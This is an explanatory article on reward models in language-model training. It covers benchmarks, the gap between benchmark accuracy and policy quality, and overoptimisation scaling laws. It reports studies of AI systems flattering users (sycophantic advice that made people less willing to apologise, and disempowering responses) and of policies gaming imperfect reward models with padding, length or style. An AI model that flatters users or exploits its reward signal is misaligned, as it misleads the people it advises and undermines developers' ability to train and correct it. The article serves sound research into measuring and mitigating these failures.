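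Developers seldom train on raw clicks alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which they call a preference model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the next response could disempower the user, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus labelled every response as disempowering or not. The researchers used the reward model's scores for best-of-n selection among these responses. For comparison, they repeated the selection with two artificial scorers, one that always chose a disempowering response if there was one and one that always avoided them.

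As n grew, the share of disempowering responses selected by the ordinary reward model changed little. This is better than the thumbs data alone would suggest, since selecting for approval might have raised the share. But the reward model also often failed to select a safer response when one was available, so on these prompts it would do little to help a developer correct the bias in user ratings. The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result does not show how often disempowering responses occur in ordinary use.

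### Flattering advice that people prefer

The Claude study could not compare two responses to the same person. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to flattering or critical responses.

In one study, 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

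For the general advice questions, the endorsement rate counts only responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. The typical model gave such a response to 885 of the 3,027 questions, so the rate describes what models do when they take a side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same title that even when the count included other responses, models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

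*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the human baseline. Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not resemble ordinary conversation, and that people flatter one another too. Cheng's team replied that outsiders with no stake in a conflict are one reasonable standard, and that the result held when they used paid online workers instead. They accept that close friends might answer differently. Even if friends' flattery made the models look less unusual, the models' advice would be no better.

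The objection does not apply to the three experiments, which compared responses with each other and had 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had blamed the person asking, then read a response that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Its hidden instructions were to treat the user's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and morally unacceptable.

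In the live conversations, people who had the flattering version:

- rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale;
- were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points;
- rated the responses about 9% higher in quality;
- were 13% more likely to say that they would use the model again for similar questions.

The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50% of people who had read a flattering response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the response made a significant difference to these judgements, although participants trusted the supposed human more.

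The experiments had no neutral condition because readers often took neutral responses as support. They therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. The live study also did not establish who had been in the wrong. Reluctance to apologise is a harm only if an apology was due, and some participants may not have owed one. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because a large group of outsiders had already blamed the person asking.

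This problem is harder to fix than the one on Twitter, where asking people what they wanted exposed a gap between their behaviour and their answers. The participants here had time to think and answered a direct question about quality, yet they still favoured the response that made them less willing to put things right. Many described the flattering model as objective or fair. The considered self was mistaken about the benefit, so a developer could not correct the error merely by asking people what they want.

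### Getting more out of logged behaviour

Ignoring logged behaviour would discard a great deal of information. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely have users' stated preferences, so engagement is the main signal they can rank by. The objections are also weaker for many uses. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude.ai conversations, and a programmer who approves of a response has often been able to run the code. The problems are concentrated in conversations where users want agreement and cannot easily check the advice.

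A user's next message can be more informative than a click. For example, a pasted error message shows that the code failed and where. Sharma and colleagues used later messages to find actualized harm, such as users who wrote that a message Claude had drafted did not sound like them. They found actualized distortion of actions in 0.018% of conversations and of beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice often do not come back to say so. Later messages can also be misleading, since a program that counted every message of thanks as a success would have included some conversations involving conspiracy theories.

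Return visits avoid one weakness of session length. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse can prolong a visit, but only a considered decision can start one. Some researchers have therefore built recommendation systems that learn from when users come back. But a return shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much. In the numerical example, the user would return for a benefit of either 1 or 7. The user's expectation may also be wrong. Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the flattering model, so a chatbot trained on return visits could learn to flatter.

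Combining logs with a small number of direct questions is more promising. A company could ask a few users whether a visit was worth their time, then rely on session length only for the kinds of content where users tend to rate longer visits as more worthwhile. Milli and other researchers earlier developed a similar method, which counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they value. For personal advice, the company would need to ask later and about something more specific than satisfaction, such as whether the user had made up with a friend.

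## Reward model benchmarks and the models trained from them

A developer who trains on human comparisons has to choose a reward model. The surest way is to train a policy from each candidate and ask people which policy they prefer, but each trial requires a training run and thousands of human judgements. Developers therefore look for a test they can run first, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and responses on which anyone can measure a reward model's pairwise accuracy.

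### RewardBench and the first check against people

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Its code pairs match a correct program with a buggy one, and its safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and an answer when it is harmless. Leading reward models soon scored above 90%.

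Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that benchmark builders often make the worse response artificially, for example by altering a good one. Such errors may not resemble those a policy makes during training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on responses by 20 language models. It also includes 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each.

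They then tested whether benchmark scores predict the results of training. They chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used one policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the response that a reward model scored highest with another of the 16. They trained a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among the trained copies and a few unmodified models.

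A reward model's accuracy on the Arena votes was the best predictor of its policy's popularity. Frick and colleagues put PPE's correlation with popularity at 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it. Two of the nine reward models, both developed by Skywork, score 92.5% and 93.8% on RewardBench (Liu, Miao and colleagues, *DynaCF*, 2026). The policies trained from them received Arena ratings of 1,176 and 1,173, no better than the untrained policy's 1,178. The best of the nine policies reached 1,216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the untrained policy.

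All nine reward models had high RewardBench scores, so the small differences among them may partly have reflected how closely their makers had tuned them to the benchmark. The negative correlation is therefore not a reason to choose reward models with low scores. PPE's correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain, because with nine reward models its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine policies, which favours measures that did well by luck.

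PPE had a further advantage because its votes came from the same website as the votes on the trained policies, and that website's users may share a taste for certain styles. When the researchers adjusted the policies' ratings for style, reward models' accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the ratings slightly less well, while their accuracy on the part with checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

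### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, so reward model developers are less likely to have trained on them. In five of its six domains (factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The sixth contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

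Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of the drop probably comes from the format, which requires a model to score the good response above all three bad ones. A model that does this for each bad response 90% of the time, independently, will do it for all three only 73% of the time. When Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the same items into ordinary pairs in *R-Align*, the language-model judges they tested chose correctly 83% to 93% of the time.

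Malik and colleagues checked the benchmark against two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-n sampling, in which each of 113 reward models picked one of 16 responses to each question from seven test sets, mostly in mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. In this test, the benchmark separated only the weakest reward models from the rest. Reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring ones produced clearly worse policies, because they were built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. The researchers advise developers to apply a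 high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Later reinforcement learning experiments also found a weak relation. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Every accuracy measure they tried correlated below 0.4 with the gain in quality, and for some language models the correlation was negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training. The main experiment used another reward model in place of human judgement, but the pattern was similar when a GPT model compared the trained models' responses.

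Lai and colleagues compared two judges with similar benchmark scores. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B scored 88.5%, and they were within a point of each other on two other tests. The researchers then trained identical policies, using a different judge to supply the rewards for each. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, code and general helpfulness, the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

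### How a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Suppose a policy can answer a question in four ways. A benchmark contains the first three answers but not the fourth, which is padded, because the models that wrote its responses rarely padded them. The table gives the scores from two reward models and how often the ideal policy would give each answer after training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, using the exp(score/β) weights described earlier.

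| Answer | Starting share | Accurate model's score | Share after training | Rough model's score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 30% | 1.0 | 17% | 1.0 | 98% |
| Vague | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.2 | under 0.1% |
| Wrong | 29% | 0.2 | under 0.1% | 0.6 | 2% |
| Padded nonsense | 1% | 1.5 | 83% | 0 | under 0.1% |

The accurate reward model ranks all three benchmark pairs correctly, while the rough one ranks two correctly and scores the wrong answer above the vague one. Yet the policy trained with the accurate model writes padded nonsense 83% of the time. The rough model's mistake has little effect because the policy trained with it almost stops giving either the wrong answer or the vague one.

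Testing both reward models on the starting policy's own answers would not have exposed the problem. The padded answer would appear in about 3% of the pairs, and the accurate model would still score higher, at 97% versus 65%. A developer would have to repeat the test as the policy changed.

How soon the error does damage depends on how rare the padded answer is. For a simplified policy, Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores on sufficiently rare responses have almost no effect during a training run of limited length, though the responses must be rarer for a longer run. A short run might therefore stop before the policy starts padding its answers, while a longer one with the same reward model would continue into overoptimisation.

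A reward model's accuracy also depends on where the responses come from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. The one trained only on other models' responses was 76% accurate on pairs of such responses but 59% accurate on pairs of the policy's own. The one trained only on the policy's responses was 63% accurate on other models' responses and 66% accurate on the policy's. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked the first higher, although the second was more accurate on the responses the policy was producing at the start of its training.

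### Scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce a poor policy. Suppose one scores the four answers in the table 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and 0. It ranks them all correctly, including the padded answer, but the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would give the clear answer only 43% of the time because the scores are too close together to move the policy far.

Razin and colleagues measure this closeness by the reward variance,

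variance = average of (r(x, y) − average score)²

taken over the responses y that the policy itself gives to the prompt x. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound that grows as variance^(−1/3). If everything else stays the same, cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates good and bad answers sharply for one policy may give nearly equal scores to everything another policy writes, which is one reason why no single ranking of reward models suits every developer.

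Multiplying all the scores by ten or lowering β would work in the example. But it would also widen the gaps on prompts where the reward model already separates responses strongly, which could push the policy too far on those prompts. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale to make the comparison fair.

They tested the theory on a small policy, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. Besides the five reward models they had trained, they made one by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. This made it 100% accurate, but the policy trained from it improved much more slowly than those trained from less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ArmoRM's score, while accuracy on other models' responses had a correlation of −0.51.

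The negative correlation is due in large part to that artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always negatively related to improvement. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer runs, policies trained from less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner, and further training could make them worse. Accuracy therefore still matters for whether a policy learns the right thing, even though high variance helps it learn quickly.

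### Errors that help

Some mistakes in the scores can even speed up training. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, an update pushes each response up or down by

push = probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer with a true reward of 0.6 40% of the time, an excellent answer with a true reward of 1 1% of the time, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.25. If the push towards each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.14 and the excellent one 0.0075. The policy therefore first shifts towards the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If a reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer would get an upward push. This mistake would lower the reward model's measured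 accuracy but help the policy.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the bad responses all score below the policy's average, because training will then rarely make them more common. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4.

The same effect can arise with rubrics that give partial credit. The researchers trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting a response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half marks for each sometimes taught it only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach both. Partial credit worked in other cases, including some where rewarding only complete success failed.

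### Length, formatting and tone

Style can mislead real reward models, much as padding does in the example. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons in the standard way and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses as well as their content. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, got 91.3% of the easy pairs right but only 41.3% of the hard ones, where style is misleading. The larger, with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.3% and 49.8%. Random guessing would score 50%, so style led the smaller model to choose the worse response in hard pairs more often than the better one.

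Length is a particularly poor guide to correctness. In Frick and colleagues' tests with checkable answers, a "naive verbosity" baseline chose the correct response 46% of the time, and only 31% on one set of programming problems.

If a reward model favors longer responses, a policy trained from it can learn to write them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes policies trained from reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its rewards by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The policy trained from the larger model also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily produce policies that did better on a chat benchmark.

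A reward model's preference for agreement is harder to isolate than its preference for bullet points. Researchers can remove bullet points from an answer without changing its content, but they can't do the same with its agreement with the user. The closest evidence comes from the Claude study, which tested Anthropic's reward model and found that it neither favoured nor reliably avoided disempowering responses.

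### Rewording that reverses a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) presents many cases where a paraphrase changes which answer a reward model prefers, which should not happen if the model responds to quality. The researchers started from pairs of answers that four reward models had ranked correctly, then searched for small wording changes that kept the meaning but reversed the ranking. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred advice to try breathing exercises over a reply that welcomed the user's drinking. After both were lightly paraphrased, it preferred the reply that welcomed the drinking. Adding a sentence that called the bad answer safe and the good one potentially harmful could also reverse the ranking.

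Two of the reward models were among the leaders on RewardBench, so a high score does not rule out this weakness. But the researchers searched for rewordings that reversed a preference and kept only those, so their data does not show how often an ordinary paraphrase would do the same. Even rare reversals are a concern because reinforcement learning also searches for responses that score well, but the experiments did not test whether a policy would find these particular reversals.

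### Corrections and whether they improve policies

Liu and colleagues try to prevent reliance on style during reward model training. They make a copy of each preferred response with plainer formatting, wording or tone, and measure how much the current reward model's output changes. Pairs with large changes get less weight in the next update. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger. On RewardBench 2, the gains were 2.6 and 0.1 points, respectively. They did not train a policy from either reward model, and accuracy near 50% on hard pairs leaves many errors that a policy could exploit.

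*Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a learned correction to its score, based on patterns in the model's internal activity. The correction repaired between 21% and 82% of the reversals caused by paraphrase, depending on the reward model and dataset, but in most cases accuracy on the original pairs fell somewhat. This method also has not been tested in policy training. The researchers suggest using the same patterns to watch for exploitation while a policy learns.

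Lai and colleagues did train policies, using judges that explain their verdicts. They noticed that a judge may pick the better answer for a bad reason. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. This may explain why the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse, since a policy can add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

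The researchers then counted a verdict as correct only if the reason was also sound. Across seven judges, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. However, one judge, RRM-32B, accounts for much of that difference. Without it, the correlations calculated from the other six judges' published HelpSteer3 scores are about 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a fair guide to policy quality among the six judges that worked, but it did not reveal that RRM-32B would fail.

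Training a judge only to give correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9% of its correct verdicts. Lai and colleagues' method rewards the judge only when both verdict and reason are right, which cut the share to 29.2%. They then used each judge to train the same policy, whose average score over eight tests was 53.9 at the start:

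| Judge used to train the policy | 8-billion-parameter judge | 14-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The gains were mainly on general chat tests. The policy became slightly worse at competition mathematics, although training the judges on reasons limited the loss. Lai and colleagues did not ask people to compare the policies. They also relied largely on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to set the standard for a sound reason. It wrote the reference explanations and, in the benchmark tests, checked whether the judges' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of any model tested as a judge, as one would expect, since its reasons were compared with its own explanations.

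## What happens when a reward model is optimised hard: OpenAI's simulated-preference experiments

During overoptimisation, the proxy score keeps rising while the policy gets worse, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell when the decline begins. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for that point by replacing the human raters with a large reward model that could score any response.

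Collecting judgements from real people would have cost too much. The researchers needed measurements at many points in many runs to fit formulas to the curves, and each measurement would have required a large number of human comparisons because neighbouring versions of a policy differ only slightly in quality.

### A large model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true quality of a response. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

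The researchers then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked its gold score. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses, but picked one about a tornado from 100. The proxy score of the chosen response rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

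### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d = √KL. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Suppose no two responses have the same proxy score, and let u be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given one. That response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and it could be any of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning responses gives

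KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 1.84 and d is 1.35. For n = 1,000, the KL divergence is 5.91 and d is 2.43, so drawing about 60 times as many responses less than doubles d.

The formulas that best matched the average gold score were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how fast quality rises with distance, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the results they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to zero distance, because its slope there is infinite.

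Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

and the gold score at the peak is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning,

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold score at the peak is β times that distance.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2:

| Responses drawn (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
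| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the response that the proxy reward model scores highest out of 16 achieves 90% of the possible gain in simulated preference. Getting the remaining 10% takes nine times as many responses. Increasing the number to 60,000 loses a third of the gain, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

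After its peak, the gold score falls more gently under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. At twice the peak distance, reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its peak gain and best-of-n keeps none, whatever the values of α and β. But the position of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the proxy's quality. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 0.74 when d = 7.4. Reducing β by a quarter moves the peak to d = 20 and doubles the peak gold score.

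Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement, so a KL limit chosen for one method can't be carried over to the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL distance, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

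The researchers attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Independent noise in the proxy makes the score of a selected response overstate its quality, but under their assumptions this noise can't explain the fall by itself.

### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a given size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all proxies, while β fell as they grew.

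More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Proxies with similar losses on held-out comparisons tended to reach similar gold scores, whether they achieved those losses through size or data, though the evidence for this is weak. This result does not conflict with the finding that benchmark accuracy predicts poorly in more varied collections of reward models, because all these proxies learned from the same gold model.

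The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

Policies trained with different KL penalties had the same gold score at the same distance. A stronger penalty made the policy stop at a shorter distance, much as ending the run early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, so a developer could have mistaken it for an improvement. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

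### The same curve without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and varied how freely each model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 stood in for human judges by comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

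Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies allowed to diverge further often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did Gao's other curve, a quadratic in d, so the data did not favour either.

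The policy can still go wrong because its training data covers few of the possible responses. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with either. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the policy is to give A relative to B, so a policy that almost always gives C can have just as low a loss as one that gives A and B half the time each.

### How much optimisation the data can support

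Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move.

The argument compares training to picking the best item from a shortlist. If gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m random responses is about σ√(2 log m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't reveal anything better than the best of those. A budget of K limits the gain to σ√(2K), which is roughly the best of e^K responses. The smaller of 2M and e^K therefore sets the limit.

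The researchers tested the part of the law that concerns data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. They also reweighted the responses by exp(score/β), which imitates ideal reinforcement learning without training a policy.

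Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, the square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. Log M without the square root fit the results about as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the measured benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts.

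If the law holds, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only 11%. The KL budget should grow in step with the natural log of the number of comparisons, so the same increase justifies adding 2.3 to it.

### Decline or plateau

For a fixed amount of data, Aouad and colleagues' 2026 formula levels off as K grows, while both of Gao's curves turn down. They differ because the formula describes the best policy within the budget, and a policy need not use the whole budget. Aouad and colleagues' experiments recorded the highest point of each curve, which cannot fall when the search extends to larger n.

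Their theory also assumes an unusually good proxy, which gives each response its expected gold score given the data. Raising the score on such a proxy cannot lower expected quality. Quality can decline only if the proxy increasingly overrates some of the responses the policy moves towards, as real reward models do. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that performance past the limit can "plateau or degrade".

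Results from actual training are mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold model. Over eight matched settings, the final policy's gold rating averaged 60 Elo points below the run's best when the judge gave only a verdict, and 130 points below when it reasoned first. By the usual Elo formula, the best version would beat the final one in 59% and 68% of comparisons, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the decline, because the highest of nearly 50 noisy ratings probably benefited from luck. Some runs had their highest rating at the last measurement.

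Larger policies peaked earlier in these experiments when the judge reasoned first, a pattern Gao and colleagues had not seen. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 of 460, and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320.

Together, the experiments suggest that performance on the simulated preferences eventually declines if training continues against a fixed, imperfect proxy. The timing varies so much that a run of ordinary length may end on the plateau or even before it.

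### A gold model is not a person

A gold model also makes errors. In the riddle about holes and water, the response that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 called a pothole "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate". The gold model scored this at 0.55, above "A sponge". In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line, and a person reading several of them would surely have disliked the repetition. When a different judge compared policies from the two kinds of training, the kind that the gold model scored higher won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

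Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If a policy exploited errors that the proxy and the gold model share, the gold score would rise while real quality fell, so real quality could peak earlier than the gold score does.

Studies with real people have nevertheless found the same rise and fall. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues trained a reward model on crowdworkers' comparisons for 10,000 instructions and had people judge the optimised policies. As n or the number of training steps increased, the policies' win rates rose and then fell. In human evaluations reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), an ordinary reinforcement learning policy had improved after 79 steps but was much worse after 158, although its proxy score rose throughout.

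The choice of simulated human still matters. When a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the crowdworkers, Dubois and colleagues saw no decline, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results. The decline returned when they used 13 different simulated raters and reversed 25% of the labels at random. They suggest that people's inconsistency causes the decline by making reward models worse. Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause, because the decline also appeared in Gao's experiments, where the gold model's labels were consistent. The human studies therefore support the shape of Gao's curves, but a developer can't assume that values of α and β from a simulation will hold for people.

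### Early stopping, fresh labels and ensembles

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. The curve is flat there, so the exact stopping point matters little. On the best-of-n curve, a developer who stops 20% short of the best distance loses only 4% of the gain. People still have to compare a few versions of the policy to find the peak, because the proxy score does not show where it is. Early stopping also cannot raise the peak, because it leaves the proxy's errors in place.

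Fresh labels could raise it. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy on the current policy's responses before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives

R = k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and d = 7.4, a single round reaches 0.74, two rounds gain 0.51 more than that, and four gain 1.02 more. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further improvement of the same size requires more labelling than the last. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It must also fail for large k, because the formula does not hold over very short distances.

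The labels have to be new as well as the responses. Raychev and colleagues' policies generated new pairs throughout training, but the same judge assessed them all, and performance still declined in many runs.

An ensemble is a set of proxies that score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with different random starting points. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

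mean − λ × variance

Suppose four proxies give a padded answer 2 points and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give a sound answer 1 point. The padded answer scores higher than the sound one on the mean (1.4 to 1), but lower on the minimum (−1 to 1) and on the penalised mean with λ = 0.5 (0.68 to 1).

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and smaller proxies, with and without reversing 25% of the labels. In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, the gold score did not decline when they used an ensemble's lowest score or penalised mean. It did decline with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

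In reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited the policy's improvement. The human evaluations above give the method some support. The policy trained on the lowest score of an ensemble was about as good after 158 steps as after 79, while the ordinary policy got much worse over the same period.

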